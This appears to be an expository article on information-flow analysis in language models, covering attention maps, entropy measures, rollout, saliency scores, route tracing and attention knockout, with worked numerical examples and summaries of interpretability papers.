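# Information-flow analysis of attention in language models: anchor tokens and the entropy of predictions across layers

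## How does information move through a language model, and what is being measured?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes by picking likely ones. Information-flow analysis traces, layer by layer, how one token's content affects the model's output elsewhere in the text. It is part of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) motivates this research by noting that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

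Papers in this area often report that a few tokens act as anchors, gathering information from other tokens and passing it on, and that a model's prediction grows more certain in later layers. Both findings describe numbers computed inside the model, and a single short prompt can show where those numbers come from.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Suppose each word in the prompt "Paris is the capital of" is one token. The model then has five positions, and a good next token is "France". Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. The original model used 512 numbers per token. iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026), uses 4,096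 and has a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens. To represent word order, the original design added a pattern of sines and cosines that differs by position.

The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, 32 of them in iLLaDA. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to the vector that came in:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. After any layer, the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the negative, and they saw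 hints that some components do this.

After the last layer, the output head, another learned matrix, turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

So the prediction depends only on the vector at "of", but the word "of" by itself is a poor clue to "France". Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the token vector goes straight to the output head. Given our prompt, such a model could at best reproduce how often each word follows "of" in general. To do better, a model needs layers that move information about "Paris" to the last position.

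### Attention moves information sideways

At every position, an attention layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j measures how well the two match, and softmax turns the matches into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. Position i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, which another learned matrix maps back to the width of the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues write the weighted sums for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. They divide by √d because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are so small that training barely changes the weights.

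For example, suppose the scaled scores of "of" against "Paris", "is", "the", "capital" and "of" itself are 3, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Softmax gives weights of about 0.73, 0.04, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, so the value vector at "Paris" dominates the mixture unless it is tiny. The weight only scales the value vector, so if training has made that vector nearly zero, even a weight of 0.73 moves almost nothing from "Paris" to "of".

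An attention head has one set of query, key and value matrices. The original model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, and iLLaDA runs 32. Each head has its own weights, so the attention from "of" to "Paris" is many numbers, one for each head in each layer.

Unlike attention, the feed-forward part processes each position separately, and it applies the same calculation to all of them. In the original model, it expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and compressed the result back to 512. Changing the vector at "Paris" just before this step therefore doesn't change the feed-forward output at "of". The output head also processes each position separately. In a standard transformer, attention is thus the only way information moves between positions, while the residual stream carries information up through the layers at one position. Ali, Caso and colleagues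 (2026) call these horizontal and vertical flow in *Entropy-Lens*.

A position therefore soon holds information from more than the token that started there. Suppose a head in layer 3 adds something from "Paris" to the vector at "capital", and a head in layer 20 gives a high weight from "of" to "capital". The second head may be carrying the word "capital", the name of the city, or both, and the weight doesn't show which. If anchor tokens exist, information must arrive at their positions in one layer and move to other positions in a later one.

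Several recent open models are an exception to the rule that only attention moves information. These hybrid models replace most standard attention layers with linear attention, which compresses the past into a fixed-size state, updated token by token. Qwen3.5-9B has three linear-attention layers for every standard one, and the Granite-4.0-H models keep only four standard attention layers out of forty. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Removing just the earliest linear-attention layer cut accuracy to 5 per cent or less, even with every standard attention layer intact. In Qwen3.5-9B, they also copied the output of one linear-attention block, at the final position only, from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in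 97 to 99 per cent of cases. A map of the standard attention weights in such a model would show the lookup but not the computation that selected which key to look up.

### Causal masks and two-way attention

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones. Before the softmax, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. With n positions, this leaves n(n+1)/2 of the n² possible pairs, or 15 of 25 in our prompt. The vector at "Paris" therefore can't draw on "capital", which comes later, and is the same whatever text follows "Paris". The first position receives nothing from other positions in any layer. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token, append it to the text and run again for the next.

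Masked diffusion models have no such restriction, and in them a "mask" is a blank that stands in for a token. During training, Nie and colleagues draw a ratio t at random between 0 and 1 and blank out each token with probability t. The model learns to recover all the blanks at once from the tokens still visible on either side, as in "Paris ___ the capital ___ France". To generate text, the program appends a row of blanks to the prompt, and the model computes a probability distribution for each one. The program fills in the blanks where the most likely token has the highest probability, then runs the model again with the new tokens in view. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaDA-V, a diffusion model that also takes images. The model generated 128-token responses in 32 steps, an average of four tokens per step.

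In practice the two designs have become more alike. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion models now divide the text into blocks, typically of 4 to 32 tokens. The model fills the blanks within a block in flexible order but completes the blocks from left to right. iLLaDA is unusual in that it was trained with two-way attention over whole sequences, though it too generates its answers one block at a time.

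Autoregressive and masked diffusion models differ in several ways that affect how information flow is measured. In an autoregressive model, the vector at position i gives the distribution for the token at i + 1, whereas in a masked diffusion model, the vector at a masked position gives the distribution for that same position, and the tokens on both sides may already be filled in. A diffusion model also runs each masked position through all its layers again at every denoising step, so a curve across layers describes only one step. An autoregressive model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens because the causal mask keeps them from changing. Under two-way attention they change a little at each step, so reusing old ones is an approximation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that diffusion models acquire their factual knowledge under a different training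 objective. These differences are reason to retest a finding from one family before applying it to the other.

### Shannon entropy

Claims about certainty rest on Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens, "France", "Europe", "Texas" and "fashion". If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy with base-2 logarithms is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If it gives "France" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits.

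The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of V tokens is log V, so Zhao and colleagues divide by log V to put every value between 0 and 1. Our flat distribution then scores 1 and the peaked one 0.12. The scale is easy to misread when the vocabulary is large. iLLaDA has a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens, so log V is about 17.2 bits. An even split among about 394 of those tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.5, which is far from half-certain in the ordinary sense. An even split among four tokens scores 0.12, the same as the peaked distribution in the toy vocabulary.

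Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If "Texas" had the 0.97 probability instead of "France", the entropy would still be 0.24 bits, although the model would now confidently predict a wrong answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P and is zero only when the two are identical. The divergence between the "France" and "Texas" distributions is 6.3 bits. Barez and colleagues list comparing a model's outputs before and after an intervention as one of the common uses of KL divergence.

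### Three quantities with the same name

Papers on language models apply the word "entropy" to at least three different things.

Prediction entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at a given layer. In a diffusion model, the distribution is instead over the token that fills the blank. Normally only the top layer feeds the output head, so researchers measure entropy at lower layers by applying the output head to them directly, a technique called the logit lens. Ali and colleagues used it on twelve autoregressive models and found that entropy in GPT models starts high and gradually falls, whereas in Llama models it starts low, rises and stays high for many layers, and falls at the end.

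Attention entropy applies the same formula to the attention weights of one position. The weights in the "Paris" example have an entropy of 1.34 bits out of a possible 2.32, or 0.58 after normalisation. This measures how widely the position draws on the text, not which word will come next. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compared attention entropy with prediction entropy over 97,995 generated tokens and found a correlation of only −0.19. A token can be hard to predict and still draw on only two or three earlier positions. The paper uses "anchor" for tokens with low attention entropy, which draw on few positions, whereas in most of the literature on information flow an anchor is a token that other positions draw on.

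Matrix entropy is calculated from a layer's vectors, not from word probabilities. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which show how much of the vectors' total size lies along each independent direction. They then divide each eigenvalue by the sum of the eigenvalues and, in the simplest case, apply the Shannon formula to the resulting shares. A low value means the vectors lie along a few directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows matrix entropy dropping in the middle layers of six models and then recovering. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it falls sharply after the first layer and then climbs to a peak around layer 27 of 32.

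In Llama models, by contrast, prediction entropy falls in the final layers. Within one model family, then, one entropy can be falling in the deep layers while another has only just peaked. The claim that entropy falls with depth can therefore be checked only if it specifies which distribution's entropy is meant.

### The two claims

"Information flow" also needs care, because each method defines it differently. For example, *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph in which every token is a node and the averaged attention weights are the connections. Softmax makes the weights arriving at a token sum to one, but the weights leaving it can have almost any sum. If every later position draws heavily on "Paris", its outgoing total may be far above one. A large total describes a pattern in the attention weights. Separate tests are needed to find out whether it helps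 to predict the model's answer and whether blocking those connections would change the answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the anchor claim in *Label Words are Anchors*. They studied prompts containing a few solved examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative". They propose that information from the examples collects at these label words in the shallow layers, then moves to the final position in the deep layers, where the model predicts its answer. Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim for diffusion models, where the anchors are the position being decoded and its two nearest neighbours. They call these "context tokens", but "neighbour window" is clearer because "context" usually means all the text available to the model.

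Entropy convergence is the claim that prediction entropy settles towards a low, stable value in the deeper layers. Zhao and colleagues report this pattern for the neighbour window in LLaDA-V, where entropy stays high in the shallow layers and falls in the deep ones. They interpret the fall as a sign of growing certainty. The method they build on this observation defines the deep layers as 26 to 30.

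## How are attention weights turned into a map of information flow?

The simplest map is the attention matrix, drawn as a grid in which row i shows how position i divides its attention among the positions it can attend to. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 of these grids for every text, so researchers usually average over heads, and often over layers too. Averaging hides differences between heads. If one head puts all its weight on "Paris" and another puts none there, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had put half their weight there.

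Softmax causes a worse problem because it makes every row sum to one. A head must assign all of its weight even when no position holds anything that would change its output, and the grid then has a dark cell where almost no information moved.

### Weighting by the size of the value vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by measuring the length of the vector each position contributes, instead of the attention weight alone. Let f(xⱼ) be the value vector at position j after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the width of the residual stream. The head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) to position i, so the contribution from position j has length ‖aᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖. In the earlier example, the weights from "of" were 0.73 to "Paris" and 0.10 to "capital". If f has length 0.1 at "Paris" and 2 at "capital", their contributions have lengths 0.073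 and 0.2, so "capital" now ranks above "Paris".

They tested this on BERT, an older transformer with two-way attention, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found very large weights on commas, periods and the separator token that BERT's input format places after each paragraph. Measured by vector length, these tokens contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so larger weights tended to scale shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06. This fits the idea that a head can add almost nothing to a position by putting its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which comes up again with the attention sinks of current language models.

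The same paper also includes a comparison with human judgment, which is rare in this literature. In a German-to-English translation model, the attention from each English word back to the German sentence should roughly pick out the word it translates. The best layer's error rate against a hand-made alignment was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with lengths. Lengths matched the alignment noticeably better, but the alignment shows how a translator would pair the words, which is not necessarily how the model uses them.

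A vector's length does not indicate its direction. Two long vectors can point opposite ways and cancel, or a long vector can lie along a direction that has no effect on any later layer. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, and after a few layers the vector at "capital" may contain a good deal of information from "Paris".

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with this mixing by following the weights back to the input tokens. Their method, attention rollout, has two steps. The first is to average each layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

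Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The identity matrix represents the residual stream. The other step multiplies the adjusted matrices, from the top layer to the bottom. Each entry of the product is the sum of the values of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it.

If the prompt is shortened to three tokens, "Paris", "capital" and "of", a two-layer model might have the same attention rows in both layers: (1, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "capital" and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for "of". Averaging this matrix with the identity matrix gives the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Multiplying the averaged matrix by itself gives "of" a final row of (0.235, 0.405, 0.36).

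The 0.235 for "Paris" comes from three paths:

- It stays at "Paris" in layer 1 and moves to "of" in layer 2: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
- It moves to "capital" in layer 1 and from there to "of" in layer 2: 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.
- It moves to "of" in layer 1 and stays there: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

So about 32 per cent of the share that "Paris" has in the final vector arrives through "capital". The raw attention row for "of" does not show this indirect route. An anchor token would show up as a position through which much of the other tokens' share passes.

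Abnar and Zuidema also offer a variant, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could run from each input token to the final position. A path then counts for its narrowest pipe instead of the product of its weights. On the three-token example the methods disagree about almost everything:

| Score for "of" | "Paris" | "capital" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
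| Raw attention, one layer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rollout without the identity | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Attention flow (capacities, not shares) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the identity matrix more than doubles the score of "Paris" and moves it from last place to first. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 0.5, which isn't derived from the model.

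To test these scores, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Raw attention's correlation with these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in layers 3 and 4, and 0.29 in the last layer. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow.

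The gain nearly vanished on a pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment, where last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The larger gain thus comes from a small model and a task that usually depends on a single noun. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that the evaluation had no benchmark independent of the network and compared the methods only with raw attention.

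Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so a share of 0.235 describes attention paths and may not reflect how much information the model kept. Because rollout uses only the attention weights, it gives one map per text. The map is therefore the same for explaining why the model favoured "France" and why it gave "Texas" any probability at all.

### Saliency scores

A saliency score depends on the answer because it uses the loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The goal is to find how much the loss would change if a single attention weight were zero. Testing this directly would take a separate run for each weight. A 1,000-token prompt has 500,500 connections per head under a causal mask, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 512 million runs.

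Calculus gives a cheap estimate. Let a be one attention weight, hold everything else fixed, and write the loss as L(a). A first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight line near the current value of a:

L(0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a

so that

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a · ∂L/∂a

For example, if the weight is 0.4 and the gradient is −2, removing the connection should raise the loss by about 0.8. One forward run and one backward pass give this estimate for every weight in the model at once. Wang and colleagues, in their work on label words, sum it over the heads h of layer l and take the absolute value:

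I = |Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ|

The operator ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The result is one matrix per layer, in which I(i, j) estimates how much the connection from position j to position i matters to this answer.

The score is closely related to the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues. Because the head adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼf(xⱼ) to position i, the gradient with respect to aᵢⱼ is the dot product gᵢ · f(xⱼ), where gᵢ is the direction in which a change at position i would raise the loss fastest. The saliency of one head's connection is therefore |aᵢⱼ gᵢ · f(xⱼ)|. It depends on the weight, the size of the value vector and whether that vector points in a direction that affects the answer. Some evidence suggests that including the gradient helps. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment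 by Serrano and Smith, who removed words from a text and measured how soon a classifier's decision flipped. Ranking the words by weight times gradient predicted this better than ranking them by weight alone.

The result can depend on whether the absolute value is taken before or after summing over heads. For example, if two heads have products of +0.3 and −0.3 for one connection, and both have +0.1 for another, summing first gives 0 and 0.2, so only the second connection seems to matter. Taking the absolute value in each head first gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the first connection ranks higher. Summing first estimates the net effect of cutting a connection in every head of the layer at once, while summing last adds up the size of each head's effect, regardless of sign. Wang and colleagues report that both methods gave quite similar results in their experiments, but the results may differ in a model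 whose heads often have opposing effects.

The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the loss changes in a straight line as the attention weight changes. Suppose a model is choosing between "France" and "Texas", and the score of "France" is higher by ten times the attention weight on "Paris". With a weight of 0.73, the model is almost certain of "France", so the loss and its gradient are close to zero, and the estimated effect of removing the connection is only 0.005. Actually removing it makes the two answers equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69, about 140 times the estimate. A connection can thus get a tiny saliency score because it makes the model almost certain of the correct answer. The estimate also holds the other weights fixed, whereas blocking a connection before the softmax makes the remaining weights grow.

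### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, represent the model's computation as a graph. Its nodes are the vectors at each position after each attention and feed-forward block. Its edges represent the terms summed to produce those vectors: the previous residual-stream vector, the feed-forward output, and each attention term aᵢⱼf(xⱼ). The method starts from the final vector at the last position, keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, follows them back to their source nodes, and repeats until it reaches the input tokens.

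An edge's importance depends on how close its vector z lies to the sum y that it helps to form:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all incoming edges. Suppose the vectors (4, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 0 and 1, so their importances are 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The vector (−1, 0) has zero importance, even though it changes the sum from (4, 1) to (3, 1). The graph can therefore leave out a component that cancels part of the output of others, as some components seem to do.

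An obvious alternative is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what changes. Researchers had already used it on GPT-2 Small to find the attention heads behind two tasks. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. In the other, it completes a range of years with a later year. The information-flow routes contained most of the same heads. Finding the routes took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

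The routes also contained several heads that patching had not found. These heads were active for nearly every prompt, whether or not it posed the task, so their effect disappears when patching compares two similar prompts. Ferrando and Voita count this in favour of their method, and they show that patching results can depend on the comparison prompt. For the task with years, the original study used comparison prompts in which the range starts at "01". The heads important for the task were just as important in these prompts, presumably because the model still needs a number above 1. Their importance fell when the range started at "00".

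Patching and route tracing have different purposes. A route shows where the contents of a vector came from. It treats the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head gave "Paris" its weight, and an edge can supply much of a vector without affecting the next token. The sparsity of the graph also depends on τ, and feed-forward blocks tend to score higher than attention heads partly because the method splits attention into many small terms but leaves feed-forward blocks whole.

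### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. They were studying text classifiers simpler than today's models, built from an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes text word by word) and a single attention layer that combined the LSTM's outputs.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. They also showed that very different weights could give the same prediction. They first shuffled a trained model's attention weights, then searched, for each text, for weights as different as possible that left the output almost unchanged, and found them easily. If a classifier labels a review negative whichever of two words has most of the weight, the weight on either word doesn't clearly explain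 the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the search for substitute weights. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, so the search could typically adjust about 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. It would be surprising if such a search failed. Jain and Wallace had also set the substitute weights directly for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

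Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to match the original classifier's predictions while moving its attention weights as far from the original's as possible. On film reviews, it scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.693. This supports Jain and Wallace, since it shows that a whole model, not just a hand-made set of numbers, can reach the same answers with quite different attention. But for equally close predictions, the weights differed less than the text-by-text search had suggested.

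They then tested whether the original weights were better than the substitutes. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and combined its outputs using weights fixed in advance. F1 on film reviews was 0.905 with the LSTM's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital records, the corresponding scores were 0.753, 0.404 and 0.503. On a dataset of anaemia types, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. On the whole, the trained weights held information about which words matter that a different network could use.

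Their test of forcing the LSTM to use equal weights is also worth copying. On two news datasets, the model did almost as well as before, with F1 falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them. In such cases, the model hardly needs its learned attention weights, whatever they show. They also retrained the original model from eight random starting points. On some diabetes texts, this alone made the weights vary a good deal, so part of the variation that had looked damning was ordinary noise.

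Whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what one wants from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Attention weights can be plausible, but neither side showed that they are faithful by themselves. Jain and Wallace's other standard, agreement with gradients, has since weakened because *Order in the Court* (2021) surveyed explanation methods and found that they tend to disagree. One sensible practice to come out of the dispute is to follow an attention map with a removal test. For instance, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to pick out the sentences in a legal case that point to a statute, then deletes the top sentences and checks whether the prediction changes.

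None of this settles the question for language models with dozens of attention layers. Their maps are, if anything, harder to interpret, because information passes through many positions and the architecture favours some of them.

### How much of the map comes from the architecture?

If the three-token example is extended with more layers that have the same attention rows, the rollout share of "Paris" in the final vector grows from 23.5 per cent after two layers to 89 per cent after ten and 99.98 per cent after 32. This happens even though "of" never gives "Paris" an attention weight above 0.2. Under the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so every path that leads back to it ends there. Abnar and Zuidema tested models without a causal mask, but warned that in models with one, both of their methods would favour early tokens unless researchers corrected for it.

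If real models behaved like this, almost nothing but the first token would affect their output, which is plainly false. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the error to the treatment of the residual stream. They replace the fixed half with a measured quantity:

λₜ = ‖Attention(X)‖ / (‖X‖ + ‖Attention(X)‖)

where X holds all the vectors entering layer t. The matrix for that layer is then (1 − λₜ)I + λₜA, so ordinary rollout is the case in which λ is 0.5 everywhere. They prove that as layers are added without limit, the whole share goes to the first token if the λₜ add up to infinity, and does not if their sum is finite. A constant λ of 0.01 would eventually lead to collapse, while λₜ = 1/t² would not. In most of the models they measured, attention's contribution shrinks with depth.

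At realistic depths, the theory predicts that influence is U-shaped across token positions. The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens and the residual stream shifts it towards recent ones, so tokens in the middle have the least. This may help explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

To test the prediction, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the predicted token responds to a small change in each input token's vector, averaged over 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. They compared this with rollouts that used no information about the texts' content. For the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, the rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was −0.57 without the residual stream and 0.91 with it. For the smaller MPT-7B, it rose from −0.43 to 0.88. A further adjustment for average content brought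 the shape of the predicted curve closer to the measured one for BLOOM, but lowered the rank correlation to 0.83 for BLOOM and 0.53 for MPT-7B.

The tests cover models with ALiBi, a scheme that directly lowers the attention scores of distant tokens. Llama and Qwen models instead mark position by rotating the queries and keys, and the paper leaves a similarly precise prediction for that scheme as an open problem. The "measured" influence is also a gradient, so it assumes linearity, as saliency does. Averaging over many texts also removes most of what any particular word contributes.

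Still, a rollout that used no information about the text got most of the ordering right. If a map shows strong influence from the first few tokens, or from those just before the prediction, that pattern may therefore come from the architecture and appear with any text. Showing that such tokens are anchors requires comparing their influence with that of other tokens at similar positions, or with the curve predicted from the architecture.

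### Attention and saliency maps in recent studies

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these maps to study why language models are less accurate on harder questions about a short passage. The questions asked what caused an event, what would follow from a new action, or what would have happened if the facts had been different. The researchers marked the sentences containing the evidence in 500 items and computed saliency scores in Qwen3-4B. On questions about causes, the mean score from the evidence to the option the model picked was 0.169 for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. The mean score from the irrelevant text to the picked option was 0.095 for correct answers and 0.126 for wrong ones. They conclude that irrelevant facts distract the model.

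The scores are weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. On this type of question, 55 per cent of the model's wrong answers were options that state an irrelevant fact from the passage. Such an option has more in common with the irrelevant text than the correct option does, so we would expect more flow between that option and the text even if the flow did not influence the choice. Li, Huang and colleagues also put the evidence into the prompt as a separate part, and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.6 per cent depending on the type of question. But this also tells the model which sentences matter, so it would probably help even if their explanation of the errors were wrong. They also mention a check that masks attention, which tests the claim more directly.

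The token graph of Dong and colleagues has been better tested. They adjust each averaged attention weight for how much of the receiving token's influence reaches the answer, which removes paths that never reach it and makes the weights leaving each token sum to one. Then they inject one unit of flow at the question and record how much passes through each token. When they masked the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest flow in Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions to school mathematics problems, the final answer changed in 45.9 per cent of cases, compared with 29.5 per cent for random tokens and 14.9 per cent for those with the lowest flow. The flow score therefore helps to predict which tokens matter. However, the comparison does not include a ranking by plain attention, so it is hard to tell whether the graph adds anything.

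Averaging attention weights over layers discards their order. Information can move from "Paris" to "capital" to "of" only if the step to "capital" happens in an earlier layer than the step to "of". Rollout keeps this order, but an averaged graph can join steps that could not have followed one another, unless the model generated a new token carrying the information between the two steps.

The phrase "information flow" is also used for measures that don't involve attention. Fabian (2026), in *Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging*, applies it to change between neighbouring tokens and layers. He averages each vector's entries into a single number and uses a technique from brain imaging to draw how that number varies. This does not measure the influence of one position on another. Averaging can also hide differences between vectors. For example, (1,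 −1) and (5, −5) both average to zero, so the picture would show no flow between them.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, doubt that attention scores provide robust evidence, and measure how much one word affects another without using them. They run a model on "Newton, he", save the vector at "he", and insert it into other prompts in place of the usual vector for "he". They use the change in the model's answers to measure how much information the saved vector took from "Newton". In Llama 3.2-1B, men's names affected "he" more than they affected "she", and nouns for people affected "who" more than they affected "which".

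## How can one test whether a route matters and what it carries?

The most direct test of whether a route matters is attention knockout, which blocks a connection and measures the change in the output. An attention map describes a run without any intervention, and a saliency score only estimates the effect of removing a connection.

### Blocking a connection

To run a knockout on "Paris is the capital of", a researcher blocks attention from one position to another, such as from "of" to "Paris", in a chosen range of layers. In every head of those layers, the researcher sets the attention score from "of" to "Paris" to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does for later positions. The rest of the model runs as usual. The researcher then compares the probability of "France" with its probability in a normal run.

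In the earlier example, the scores of "of" against the five tokens were 3, 0, 0, 1 and 1. With "Paris" blocked, softmax divides the whole weight among the other four tokens. An alternative is to let softmax finish and then set the weight on "Paris" to zero, which leaves the other weights as they were:

| Weight from "of" | "Paris" | "is" | "the" | "capital" | "of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
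| Undisturbed | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Blocked before softmax | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Zeroed after softmax | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Blocking before the softmax also makes everything else the head adds 3.7 times as large. Zeroing afterwards also leaves weights that sum to about a quarter of the normal total, which never happens in ordinary use.

The choice between blocking a connection before the softmax and zeroing its weight can change the result. Suppose that by this layer the vector at "capital" also holds the name of the city. Blocking the direct connection before the softmax raises the weight on "capital" from 0.10 to 0.37, so the head gets more of the city's name indirectly, and the direct connection looks less important than it would under zeroing.

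Researchers usually block several neighbouring layers at once. If layers 15 and 16 both copy the same information from "Paris", blocking only one may change very little.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced and named the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, taking the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. They had GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) each complete about 1,200 facts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", chosen because the model got them right. They then blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J.

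Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The effects followed the same sequence across layers when the subject and the relation appeared in a different order in the sentence.

This shows when information about the subject reaches the last position, but not what it consists of. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied the output head to the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2's layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For comparison, the best of the subject's original token vectors averaged only 19 per cent in GPT-2. Most of the added information came from the early feed-forward layers. Removing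 the output of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at this position cut the share of related words by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent.

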